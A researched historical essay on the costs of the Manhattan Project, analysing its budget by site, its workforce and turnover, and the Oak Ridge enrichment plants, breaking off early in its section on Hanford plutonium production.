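# Industrial and scientific costs of the Manhattan Project, and whether new strategic weapons still need large industry

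## What the Manhattan Project spent, and on what

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The National Park Service dates its official start to 13 August 1942, with President Franklin Roosevelt's approval. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. The project tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. On 1 January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the Army.

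By the end of 1945 the project had spent $1,889.6 million, not adjusted for inflation. Only 4% of that went to Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the physicists whom popular histories dwell on designed the weapon. Most of the rest went into factories in Tennessee and Washington State that made the explosive material, and most of the project's workers built or ran those factories. This need for heavy industry may have been peculiar to one weapon in the 1940s, or it may be that any new weapon able to decide a war would first need heavy industry too. The question has become practical because future AI systems could multiply the supply of scientific thinking.

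### Fissile material and the two ways to make it

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of an atom. Each split releases more neutrons, and if enough of these split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction that grows exponentially. The project used two substances that can sustain such a reaction in a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which are called fissile materials.

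Neither uranium-235 nor plutonium can be mined in usable form. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form (an isotope) of the same element. Plutonium was unknown until early 1941, when a team under the chemist Glenn Seaborg isolated it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how each material can be produced. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 until the uranium can be used in a bomb, which is laborious because the two isotopes are chemically identical. In a nuclear reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can then extract from the uranium because it is a different element.

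The United States took both routes at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made the plutonium for the test device and the Nagasaki bomb. The Army also pursued several enrichment methods in parallel, because nobody knew which would work and Groves wanted a bomb before the war ended. The accounts therefore include the cost of haste and of backup methods, and a slower program that knew the right method in advance could have spent less.

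### The accounts to the end of 1945

*The New World*, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, printed the accounts in an appendix. It is the first volume of the *History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, and Hewlett was the Commission's chief historian. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reproduced the totals for a study of what American nuclear weapons had cost, finished in 1998. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), added the appendix's division into "plant" and "operations". The table combines the two sets of figures, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

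| Budget line | Purpose | Total | Share of total | Plant | Operations | Plant as share of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion (pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers many times over) | 512.2 | 27.1% | 458.3 | 53.9 | 89% |
| Y-12 | Enrichment by electromagnetic separation (bending beams of uranium ions in a magnetic field) | 477.6 | 25.3% | 300.6 | 177.0 | 63% |
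| S-50 | A first, partial stage of enrichment by thermal diffusion | 15.7 | 0.8% | 10.6 | 5.1 | 68% |
| Clinton Engineer Works | Headquarters and central utilities at Oak Ridge | 156.0 | 8.3% | 101.2 | 54.8 | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories | Research and trial production of plutonium | 26.9 | 1.4% | 11.9 | 15.0 | 44% |
| **Oak Ridge, all five lines** | | **1,188.4** | **62.9%** | **882.7** | **305.7** | **74%** |
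| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390.1 | 20.6% | 339.7 | 50.4 | 87% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine and other supplies | 103.4 | 5.5% | 20.8 | 82.6 | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74.1 | 3.9% | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50% |
| Research and development | Research outside the two laboratories above | 69.7 | 3.7% | 63.3 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37.3 | 2.0% | 22.6 | 14.7 | 61% |
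| Heavy water plants | A reserve in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors | 26.8 | 1.4% | 15.8 | 11.0 | 59% |
| **Total** | | **1,889.6** | **100%** | **1,382.0** | **507.6** | **73%** |

The share of spending that went to making fissile material depends on which lines one counts. The four production plants (K-25, Y-12, S-50 and Hanford) cost $1,395.6 million, or 74% of the total. Wellerstein's figure of "some 80%" requires counting more than these plants. Adding Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities brings the share to 82%, which seems fair because they existed mainly to serve the plants, though Clinton Laboratories used them too. Adding the special operating materials instead brings it to 79%. With the utilities, the materials and the heavy water plants all included, the share is 89%.

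The science share depends just as much on what is counted. Los Alamos alone accounts for 3.9% of the cost. Adding the research and development line brings the share to 7.6%, which is the basis for Ord's statement that scientific work made up 8% of the cost. Including Clinton Laboratories raises it to 9.0%, although part of that laboratory's job was to test plutonium production. When both production and research are counted as broadly as possible, production accounts for 89% of the money, research for 9% and overhead for 2%. The plant lines presumably include some research too, because the firms that built the plants had to solve new engineering problems, but the accounts give no way to separate it. A budget share also does not measure how hard the scientists were to find. Ord thinks they were scarce and that money could not have fixed this during the war.

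Ord says that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, which is the ratio of Oak Ridge's total cost to Hanford's. But the Oak Ridge total includes Clinton Laboratories, which belonged largely to the plutonium effort. Counting Clinton's cost with Hanford's instead lowers the ratio to 2.8, and comparing only the production plants gives 2.6.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein argues that the public remembered the physics anyway, partly because stories about brilliant people are more entertaining than stories about large buildings, and partly because of secrecy. Physicists in many countries already knew much of the physics, so it was the easiest part to declassify. The official report of August 1945 therefore covered it at length and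 left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering.

### What "plant" and "operations" mean

Hewlett and Anderson did not define their "plant" and "operations" columns. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers start-up and one-off costs, such as construction and big purchases, and "operations" covers daily running costs, such as wages and electricity. He takes the 73% as a rough measure of how far the project was building a production system rather than a few individual weapons.

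The guess fits most lines. K-25, a huge building full of machinery, is 89% plant, while the special operating materials, which the plants consumed, are only 20%. The research and development line fits poorly, with 91% under plant. Research groups are unlikely to have spent nine tenths of their money on buildings and equipment, so the column must include something besides construction. The Army's accountants may have treated research done before the factories ran as part of the cost of setting them up, much as a company may capitalize its development costs. Government overhead, at 61% plant, raises a similar doubt.

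Excluding the research line, both laboratories and the overhead leaves $1,247.0 million in the plant column, or 66% of all spending. The column's entries for the four production plants alone come to $1,109.2 million, or 59%. So 73% is probably too high a figure for construction, but more than half of the money still went into setting up factories. Ord, citing the same appendix, says that about two thirds went on constructing facilities, which is lower than the full column's 73% and happens to match the 66%.

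The Army's history of K-25's operations, by the Manhattan Engineer District (the project's formal name), allows a partial check on the other column. It puts the combined operating spending of Y-12 and K-25 at about $153.5 million by 30 June 1945, excluding construction, housing, central facilities and special operating materials. Hewlett and Anderson give $230.9 million for the same two plants at the end of the year. Over the same six months, spending rose from about $41 million to $50.4 million at Hanford and from about $28 million to $36.9 million at Los Alamos, although the June figures for these two sites include the running of housing and central facilities. Increases of this size look like monthly running bills, as they should if Wellerstein's reading is right. On these figures, about a third of the operating money for the two enrichment plants was spent in the second half of 1945,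 and the war ended six or seven weeks into that period.

Any "price per bomb" is misleading because the plants made up so much of the cost. Brookings divides $20 billion (spending to August 1945, in 1996 dollars) by the four bombs the project had produced, one of them never used, to get $5 billion each. This charges the full cost of the factories to those four bombs, although the factories could keep making material for more. A fifth bomb would have cost far less, but how much less is unclear. When a reader asked Wellerstein for the cost of one more weapon, he replied that nobody seems to have kept the necessary records.

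### Why the published totals differ

Much of the disagreement over the total comes down to the closing date. The appendix also lists spending month by month, and Stan Norris, who wrote the book *Racing for the Bomb*, posted that list in a comment on a second article, Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Spending ran to $344.6 million in 1943, $939.4 million in 1944, $610.3 million in 1945 and $281.0 million in 1946. The most expensive month was August 1944, at $111.4 million. Added up, the months give these running totals:

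- $1,754.6 million to the end of August 1945
- $1,910.4 million to the end of December 1945
- $2,191.5 million to the end of December 1946

A general history, *The Manhattan Project*, gives about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war," but according to the monthly figures, spending did not reach that level until the end of 1946. The $1.75 billion figure is better for the cost of producing the bombs used in the war. Only the site-by-site table, which stops at December 1945, divides the money by purpose.

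The monthly list and the site table also differ by $20.8 million, about 1%, at the end of 1945. That difference matches the plant entry for special operating materials to within about a thousand dollars. This may be a coincidence, or the two lists may have treated stocks of material differently. The difference is too small to change any of the shares above by much.

Ord's total of $1.83 billion has a different problem, in its figure for Project Silverplate, the Army Air Forces program that modified B-29 bombers to carry the bomb and trained their crews. Ord adds $76 million for Silverplate to the monthly figures to August 1945 and treats that sum as 1940s dollars, which makes it 4% of his budget. But the Brookings page lists the same figure under a heading that puts all figures in constant 1996 dollars, and a reply in the comments under Wellerstein's article on costs also gives it "in 1996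 dollars." At Brookings' conversion rate, $76 million in 1996 dollars is about $6.7 million in wartime dollars.

The smaller figure is also more believable. The program modified 46 aircraft, and Wellerstein quotes a price of around $640,000 for a new B-29. If Ord were right, the Air Force would have spent about $1.65 million per bomber on changes, training and logistics, over two and a half times the price of the aircraft. That is possible, since the spending included supplying a base on the Pacific island of Tinian, but two sources give the figure in 1996 dollars, so Ord most likely misread the unit. Correcting this lowers his total to $1.76 billion and the Air Force share to about 0.4%, and hardly changes the other shares.

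Conversions into present-day money are also inconsistent. Wellerstein puts the cost at $30 billion in 2012 dollars, Ord at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, and the National Park Service at over $30 billion in 2023 dollars. These figures cannot all come from one price index. Wellerstein chose an index based on production workers' wages, reasoning that most of the spending was on construction; a consumer price index would give a lower figure. Comparisons with other spending from the same years avoid the problem.

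### The bomb and the war economy

The project was a small part of the American war effort. Ord puts the total cost of the war to the United States at $296 billion, and Norris, citing a Pentagon fact sheet, puts it at $288 billion. The project cost between 0.6% and 0.7% of either figure. Ord calculates that this equaled nine days of war spending. The country spent $5.7 billion on tanks, about three times as much as on the project, and $5.3 billion on clothing. Even small arms, excluding ammunition, cost more than the project, at $2.2 billion. Wellerstein estimates that the B-29 fleet cost about $2.5 billion before research and development, using a unit price from Wikipedia.

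Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of that year's gross domestic product (GDP), according to Ord, and the whole program cost about 0.75% of one year's GDP. Elsewhere in the same report, he puts the peak at a two-thousandth of GDP (0.05%), one-eighth as much. The lower figure seems to compare spending in the most expensive month with a full year's GDP, so 0.4% is the better figure.

These proportions are for a very large economy already organized for war. A state with a tenth of America's output would have had to spend about 4% of its GDP in the peak year to complete the same project in the same time.

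### The people who built and ran it

The labor figures come from the *Manhattan District History*, a secret history that Groves commissioned in late 1944. Many authors wrote it under a general editor, Gavin Hadden, according to the online edition from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). Wellerstein used the monthly employment charts in the history's personnel volume to work out how many people it took to make the bomb.

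Employment by the project's contractors peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the Army set the project up. Other accounts round this up, and *The Manhattan Project* gives about 130,000. The higher figure is plausible because the contractor count leaves out several thousand soldiers and sailors. Ord estimates that at its peak the project employed almost one in 1,000 US residents and one in 500 US workers.

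According to the Manhattan District's personnel volume, the construction workforce peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944 and fell to about 47,000 by the end of that year. Employment in operations and research kept growing and reached about 69,000 in May 1945. The employment chart shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos.

The peak figure includes only the people at work on one date. Wellerstein reads from a second chart that contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, against more than 560,000 departures. Turnover averaged 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford and 17% among those at Oak Ridge, compared with 6.6% among operators at Oak Ridge. A site that loses 20% of its workers each month has to hire 2,400 people over a year to keep 1,000 posts filled, while one that loses 6.6% has to hire about 800. Turnover, more than growth in the number of posts,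 is why the cumulative figure is several times the peak.

Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, which he rounds to half a million, or one American in 250. He had no direct count, so he tried different turnover rates on the monthly employment figures, found that about 17% a month reproduced the known total of hires, and then removed the hires made after the war. The method is crude, as he more or less says himself, because turnover varied a great deal from month to month. Among construction workers at Oak Ridge, it reached about 42% in November 1945.

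Half a million is better read as the number of jobs filled than as the number of people who worked on the project, which was probably lower. Anyone who changed employers within the project may well have been counted twice. The project ran offices that interviewed departing workers and tried to place them with another contractor on the same site, and many builders moved into operating jobs when construction ended.

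Ord avoids double counting by measuring labor in person-years. From the same employment chart, he calculates a total of about 220,000 person-years, about two thirds of it in construction. If half a million people did that work, each stayed a little over five months on average.

Some workers left because they had finished their jobs, but among Hanford's builders resignations outnumbered firings by three to one. Illness accounted for 26% of these resignations, a move elsewhere for 19%, another job for 14%, poor working conditions for 13% and complaints about wages for only 2%. Most of the firings were for chronic absence. The personnel volume attributes the turnover to the isolation of the sites, the crowded housing and transport, and a building job that lasted years when construction workers were used to moving on after a few months. Secrecy made these problems worse, because managers could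 not tell people what their work was for.

Working hours also affected turnover at Hanford. In August 1943 du Pont, the chemical company building the site, cut the working week there from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. Turnover among steamfitters and electricians rose sharply. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, and turnover fell, apparently because people had come for the overtime pay.

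The project could keep up this rate of hiring only because the government put it ahead of other employers. It had first priority under the wartime labor system, so the US Employment Service could send applicants to its sites before offering them any other job. A worker who quit while still needed could be refused a certificate of availability, and without one he was in practice shut out of other work for sixty days. When machinists and toolmakers ran short, officials took them from other urgent war programs over their employers' protests. The accounts include these workers' wages but not the value of the priority, and a country that had to bid for the same people in an open market would probably have paid more.

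## Oak Ridge: separating uranium-235

Most of the money spent at Oak Ridge went on separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The three enrichment plants there had cost $1,005.5 million by the end of 1945, or 53% of the project's total spending. Before the plants were built, physicists knew how to separate the two isotopes, but nobody had a way to do it by the kilogram. Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota had separated very small amounts with a laboratory instrument by February 1940. Theorists had largely worked out gaseous diffusion by December 1941, according to the official report of August 1945 (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*).

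### Why a small difference in mass needs a large plant

Engineers could not separate the isotopes chemically, so they had to use the difference in their mass, which is a little over 1%. Gaseous diffusion works because the lighter molecules of a uranium compound move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through each porous barrier. The effect is weaker than the isotopes' difference in mass suggests, because the other atoms in the compound reduce the percentage difference in mass between the molecules, and because a molecule's speed depends on the square root of its mass. A single pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most about 0.43%.

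Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 138 of uranium-238, while uranium enriched to 90% has nine for every one, so the ratio has to increase about 1,240-fold. The gains compound from stage to stage, so at 0.43% per stage the number of stages n must satisfy 1.0043ⁿ = 1,240. This gives n = ln 1,240 ÷ ln 1.0043, or about 1,660.

A real plant needs more stages than that, because a stage gains the full 0.43% only when very little of the gas passes through the barrier. The project's theorists found it best to let half the gas through, which cuts the gain to 0.3% and raises the number of stages to about 2,400. The first laboratory test gained only 0.14%, which would have required about 5,100 stages. The official report gives roughly 4,000 stages for a purity of 99%.

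The stages also had to be big. Each stage sends half its gas forward and returns the other half to an earlier stage, so most of the uranium recirculates many times before it leaves. The official report estimates that the barriers of the first stage might have to pass 100,000 times the volume of gas that comes out at the top. The designers therefore expected to need acres of barrier and thousands of pumps.

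The number of stages depends on how enriched the uranium must be and how well the barriers work. A country that wanted only one bomb could build smaller stages and wait longer, but it would need as many stages as a country that wanted a hundred.

### Y-12: a laboratory instrument multiplied

The heavier uranium ions (charged atoms) followed a slightly wider curve in the magnetic field of Y-12's machines and landed in a separate collector. Ernest Lawrence, who led the work at the University of California in Berkeley, began with a standard laboratory setup for measuring the masses of atoms, according to *The Uranium Bomb, the Calutron, and the Space-Charge Problem* (Parkins, 2005), a memoir by a physicist who took part. Lawrence had samples of separated uranium by the end of 1941, months after he and Henry Smyth of Princeton University suggested using the method on a large scale (Nuclear Weapon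 Archive, *Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*).

One pass through such a machine, which Lawrence called a calutron, enriched uranium far more than one pass through a barrier. But each beam carried very little material, so the planners needed a great many machines. Early in 1943 they calculated that separating 100 grams of uranium-235 a day would require 2,000 sources and collectors, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010). At that rate, making the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb would have taken about seventeen months.

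The method's one commercial advantage was that a plant could start producing before it was complete. Each group of calutrons could start work as soon as the builders finished it, whereas a diffusion plant yields highly enriched uranium only when all its stages run together. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the program in Washington, backed Y-12 for this reason in December 1942, after a review committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had doubted that it could ever make a useful amount of uranium.

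Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, designed and built the plant, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation operated it. Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers made much of the equipment. The builders arranged the calutrons in large ovals, or "racetracks", of 96 tanks each. These Alpha tracks did the first stage of enrichment, and smaller Beta tracks enriched their product further.

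The blog post Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025) reprints long passages from Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, including his figures for Y-12. The first construction estimate was between $12 million and $17 million, and the planners soon raised it to $35 million. By the end of 1946 the actual costs were:

| Y-12 spending to 31 December 1946 | $ million | Share |
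|---|---|---|
| Research | 20 | 4% |
| Engineering | 6 | 1% |
| Construction | 304 | 57% |
| Operation | 204 | 38% |
| **Total** | **534** | **100%** |

Construction thus cost about eighteen times the higher of the first two figures, and about fifteen times as much as research. Groves had expected to need 2,500 people but ended up with more than 24,000 on the payroll.

Bad estimating was only part of the reason. Groves notes that the early figures were for a much smaller plant, and the plant grew partly because the physicists raised their estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer's theoretical group roughly doubled the estimate. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times more than earlier estimates had indicated, and Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. Learning more about the physics of the bomb therefore made the factory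 larger and added a great deal to its cost.

The other source of trouble was haste. The Army skipped the pilot plant, the small trial plant that a chemical company would normally build first, and went straight from Berkeley's prototypes to production. Berkeley Lab's own history describes the first racetrack as a 24-fold enlargement of the test magnet. Construction began in February 1943, while the design was still changing, and when the first racetrack started up that autumn, its vacuum tanks leaked and its welds failed. The magnets were strong enough to drag fourteen-ton tanks up to three inches out of place. Then rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils, and on 15 December Groves shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer.

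The second racetrack did little better, making about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12% by the end of February 1944. The first four Alpha tracks did not run together until April, four months late, and the first Beta tracks, which opened in March, performed so badly that the engineers had to redesign them. Smaller accidents also caused delays. A mouse got into the vacuum system and held up one group of tanks for days, and a bird that landed on an outside wire shut down a whole building.

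### The Treasury's silver

The magnets needed huge copper coils, but copper was scarce because other war industries wanted it. The Army instead borrowed silver, which conducts electricity at least as well. Daniel Bell, the Under Secretary of the Treasury, thought he could release 47,000 tons, and another 39,000 tons if Congress agreed. The project took about 14,700 tons. According to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*, contractors melted and cast the bars between October 1942 and September 1944.

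Groves valued the silver at more than $300 million, about as much as Y-12's entire construction cost, but left it out of his construction figure. That is partly fair, because the Army returned almost all of it. He put the loss at 0.035%, or about $105,000. The original agreement called for repayment six months after the war, though Inside Science reports that it took many years. The main cost was the use of the silver in the meantime, which would come to about $7.5 million a year at an illustrative interest rate of 2.5%.

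The silver probably helped more by replacing copper than by saving money. Few governments had that much silver in a vault, and one without it would have had to take copper from its weapons factories or build fewer magnets.

### K-25: the barrier came last

Kellex, which the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up for the purpose, designed K-25. The J. A. Jones Construction Company built it, and Union Carbide, a large chemical company, operated it. Stan Norris gives some of the details in a comment on Wellerstein's *Inside K-25* (2013). The U-shaped main building covered 43 acres, and its construction workforce peaked at 19,680 in April 1944. A copy of Wikipedia's *K-25* gives a peak of more than 25,000, possibly because that figure covers the whole site.

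Companies that already knew how to make similar things solved several of the engineering problems quickly. The process gas is highly corrosive, and making the diffusers, the vessels that held the barriers, entirely from the one suitable metal would have used up the national supply. Chrysler was already good at plating, and its laboratory took less than two months to find a way to coat steel with the metal. The company converted a Detroit car plant and delivered more than 3,500 diffusers under a $75 million contract. Allis-Chalmers built the pump factory in 57 days, before anyone had a precise design for the pump.

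The barrier was harder to develop because it had to have billions of tiny holes, let through enough gas without clogging, corroding or cracking, and be something a factory could make by the acre. No one could work out from the theory of diffusion what to make it from. The official report describes the search as largely trial and error, in which barriers were repeatedly announced as satisfactory and then found not to be. Groves first chose a design by Edward Norris and Edward Adler. A factory in Decatur, Illinois, was almost ready to produce it when he decided in January 1944 that a rival design from Kellex looked better. He ordered the new equipment removed and had the factory rebuilt.

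By then K-25, the largest and most expensive plant in the project, was well under construction, although a component it depended on did not yet exist in usable form. In late summer 1943 the planners had already dropped the troublesome upper stages, so that K-25 would supply uranium enriched to about 50% uranium-235 for Y-12 to enrich further. In 1944 even this looked doubtful, and the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, gave up on it and urged the Americans to expand Y-12 instead.

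The Kellex barrier worked. Operators fed gas into the first stages on 20 January 1945 and added more through the spring. According to the official report, in the copy at Nuclear Weapon Archive, the final barrier turned out far better than its developers had hoped. More or better research on the barrier might have saved a year, but Kellex would still have needed the building, the pumps and the diffusers.

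### S-50 and the decision to run the plants in series

S-50, a late addition, used thermal diffusion, in which a temperature difference across a liquid makes the lighter isotope collect on the warmer side. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, developed the method outside the Manhattan Project. The Army had passed it over because of doubts that it would work and, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)*, rivalry between the two services. According to the official history, Conant and Vannevar Bush, who headed wartime research, also thought in 1942 that it would take too long.

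In April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves suggesting that thermal diffusion be used to make slightly enriched uranium as feed for Y-12, rather than bomb material. Groves saw the value of this at once. K-25's power plant, which was nearly finished although K-25 itself was not, could supply the steam. He gave the H. K. Ferguson Company of Cleveland ninety days from 27 September to bring the thermal diffusion plant, S-50, into operation. It was to have 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant. S-50 cost about 3% as much as Y-12.

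Planners first treated the enrichment methods as competitors, but by 1945 Groves was running them in series. Under a schedule that took effect on 12 March, S-50 enriched uranium to a little under 1%, K-25 enriched it further, and Y-12 did the final enrichment. As more of K-25's stages came into use, the enrichment of its output rose from 1.1% to 7% and then to 23%, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*.

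Running diffusion and the calutrons in series used each method where it was strongest. Diffusion could handle large volumes at low enrichment, but its upper stages had caused the most trouble. Calutrons made a big separation in each pass but could not process much material, so their output depended heavily on how enriched the feed was. When operators fed a calutron uranium that was 7% uranium-235 instead of 0.7%, the same beam carried about ten times as much of the isotope. The Army had to retool some Alpha tanks to take the richer material but did not have to build another plant like Y-12.

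### What Oak Ridge had delivered by August 1945

Y-12 shipped the finished uranium to Los Alamos, so its shipments measure the output of all three plants. The government considered these quantities among its most sensitive secrets. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructed them from a top-secret appendix to the *Manhattan District History*, released on microfilm in 1977. The table uses some of his dates and gives the daily rate between each date and the one before. The last column divides the total by the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb.

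| Date | Enriched uranium shipped so far (kg) | Average enrichment | Grams per day since previous row | Hiroshima bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 2.6 | 67.5% | – | 0.04 |
| 19 November 1944 | 5.4 | 70.6% | 65 | 0.08 |
| 4 March 1945 | 26.4 | 77.2% | 200 | 0.41 |
| 20 May 1945 | 44.6 | 79.9% | 236 | 0.70 |
| 17 July 1945 | 64.3 | 81.6% | 340 | 1.00 |
| 9 September 1945 | 104.4 | 84.5% | 743 | 1.63 |
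| 30 December 1945 | 256.8 | 90.1% | 1,361 | 4.00 |
| 29 December 1946 | 1,095.8 | 95.0% | 2,305 | 17.1 |

Wellerstein is unsure whether the enrichment figures describe each batch or the running average, but he expects the difference to be small. The final total is also consistent with *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production*, which puts Y-12's production in 1945–47 at a little over a ton.

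By the middle of July 1945, plants costing over a billion dollars had produced just enough uranium for one bomb. Wellerstein estimates that a second bomb's worth would not have been ready until mid-September. His table suggests late September or early October, since Y-12 was still 24 kilograms short on 9 September and was shipping about a kilogram a day.

The gain from running the plants in series took a few months to appear. Shipments hardly rose between March and May, when much of K-25 was still out of use, and then more than tripled by early September. Operators also contributed to the increase by fixing faults in Y-12 and bringing more of its machines into use. Between 22 April and 20 May, Y-12 shipped about 212 grams a day. Had it continued at that rate, it would have reached 64 kilograms on about 19 August, after Japan had announced its surrender, instead of on 17 July.

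### How much electricity the plants used

Oak Ridge consumed about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States. Many accounts put the share at one seventh, which is about sixteen times too high. They include the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, and the Department of Energy's official history.

In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, the physicist Cameron Reed compared the wartime records and found that Oak Ridge's electricity use peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month. That was about 0.9% of the country's average monthly generation of about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplied the site. Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 megawatts, about one eighth of the TVA's capacity of 2,507 megawatts.

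Nine tenths of one percent is still a large share for one site. The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge* lists the TVA's large and reliable electricity supply among the reasons for choosing the location. Y-12 used most of the electricity, just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours from November 1943 to the end of July 1945. That is between 27,000 and 30,000 kilowatt-hours for each gram of uranium-235 it had shipped by then. Reed's household uses about 600 kilowatt-hours a month, so each gram took as much electricity as the household uses in roughly four years.

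Electricity was nonetheless a small part of the cost. Groves put the cost of Y-12's operating power at almost $10 million by the end of 1946, about 5% of his figure for operating costs. Another country would have found it harder to secure several hundred megawatts in one place during a war than to pay for them.

### What better methods saved, and what certainty cost

According to Wellerstein's figures, Y-12 shipped more uranium than ever in 1946, although its power consumption fell steeply after the war and Reed concludes that it shut down promptly. The likely explanation is that the Army closed the Alpha tracks, which made up most of the plant, because K-25 could now do their work, and kept the smaller Beta tracks running to finish K-25's product. Gaseous diffusion then became the preferred American method, and the government began adding diffusion plants to K-25 in 1946.

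The change greatly reduced Y-12's operating cost per kilogram of uranium-235. *The New World* gives Y-12 $177.0 million for operations by the end of 1945, and Groves gives $204 million by the end of 1946, which leaves about $27 million for that year. Y-12 had shipped 231 kilograms by the end of 1945 and shipped another 810 in 1946, so its operating cost per kilogram fell from about $765,000 to about $33,000. These figures overstate the saving because they omit the running costs of K-25, which was doing most of the separation by then. The two sources may also define operations differently. But the drop is more than twentyfold, so these problems probably don't account for all of it. The improvement came without a new discovery in physics.

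However, it depended on a plant that had cost half a billion dollars. Better ideas reduced costs at Oak Ridge by making better use of existing plants.

Research and engineering came to $26 million at Y-12, or 5% of Groves's total, but this surely understates the cost of finding out whether the method would work, because the project skipped its pilot plants and learned from the full-sized ones. When the first racetrack failed, its builders learned what a pilot plant would have taught them, but the accounts record the cost of the racetrack as construction. The official report, in its chapter on diffusion, says that "strictly speaking, there was no pilot plant" for K-25 either, only a series of rigs that tested parts of it.

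A more generous calculation would assume that a planner who knew in 1942 that K-25's barrier would eventually work might have built K-25 alone. Y-12 and S-50 together cost $493.3 million by the end of 1945, or 49% of the spending on the three plants, so this knowledge could have saved at most about half. The actual saving would have been smaller because K-25 would have needed the upper stages that the planners had dropped. The uranium also would not have been ready in the summer of 1945. Much of the spending on Y-12 went toward having a bomb a year or so earlier, which certainty about K-25 would not have made possible.

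The planner would still have had to spend at least $512 million on a diffusion plant, nearly seven times what the project spent on Los Alamos. He could have avoided that cost only by using a different process, such as the gas centrifuge, which the project's Military Policy Committee had cut from its production plans in November 1942.

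## Hanford: making plutonium in reactors

Plutonium let the project avoid isotope separation, because chemists can extract it from uranium with ordinary reactions. In 1940 a team at Berkeley under Edwin McMillan bombarded uranium with neutrons and found element 93, neptunium, which decays into element 94, plutonium. The team, by then led by Seaborg, isolated plutonium early in 1941, and his experiments showed that it undergoes fission much as uranium-235 does. According to Ord, American physicists had worked out in May 1940, before anyone had isolated the element, that one of its isotopes should work in a bomb and that a reactor should be able to produce it.

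A graphite reactor can also run on unenriched natural uranium, because the graphite slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily.

Discovering plutonium was cheap. Ord puts all American government spending on the bomb in the three years before the Army's project at about $15 million, and the search for new elements was a small university effort by comparison. Producing plutonium in quantity cost several hundred million dollars.

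### From Chicago to Clinton

Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942. The team belonged to the Metallurgical Laboratory, the University of Chicago group in charge of plutonium research. The pile proved that a controlled chain reaction was possible but made almost no power. Hanford's first reactor, the B Reactor, was designed to produce 250 megawatts, which the Nuclear Museum describes as more than a million times the pile's power.

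X-10, an air-cooled reactor at Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, came between the two. It began producing plutonium in November 1943, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives X-10's initial design output as 1,000 kilowatts, so each Hanford reactor was to be 250 times as powerful. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors in several countries, puts the increase at a little under a hundredfold, presumably because X-10 later ran well above its design power.

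Clinton Laboratories, the pilot plant for the plutonium effort, had cost $26.9 million by the end of 1945, about 7% of what Hanford cost. The enrichment effort had no such pilot plant. The first plutonium from Clinton's X-10 reactor reached Los Alamos in April 1944, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021), and tests on it showed that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory was designing. The designers had to switch to implosion, a much harder method. Hanford's plutonium did not arrive until February 1945. Without Clinton, Los Alamos might have learned of the problem only then, five months before the bomb test.

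X-10 helped less with the design of Hanford itself. Construction in Washington State began in March 1943, eight months before X-10 made any plutonium. The Hanford reactors would also be cooled by water instead of air, and there was no time to build a second pilot plant to test this.

### DuPont's factory and the towns it needed

Groves wanted one company to design, build and run the plutonium works. DuPont was one of the country's largest industrial firms and usually designed and built its own plants. Its executives protested that they knew nothing about nuclear physics. They were also wary of war contracts. DuPont had made 40% of the Allies' smokeless powder in the First World War, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, and critics had later attacked it as a profiteer. It took the job for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so the accounts include none of the profit that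 most governments would have to pay a main contractor.

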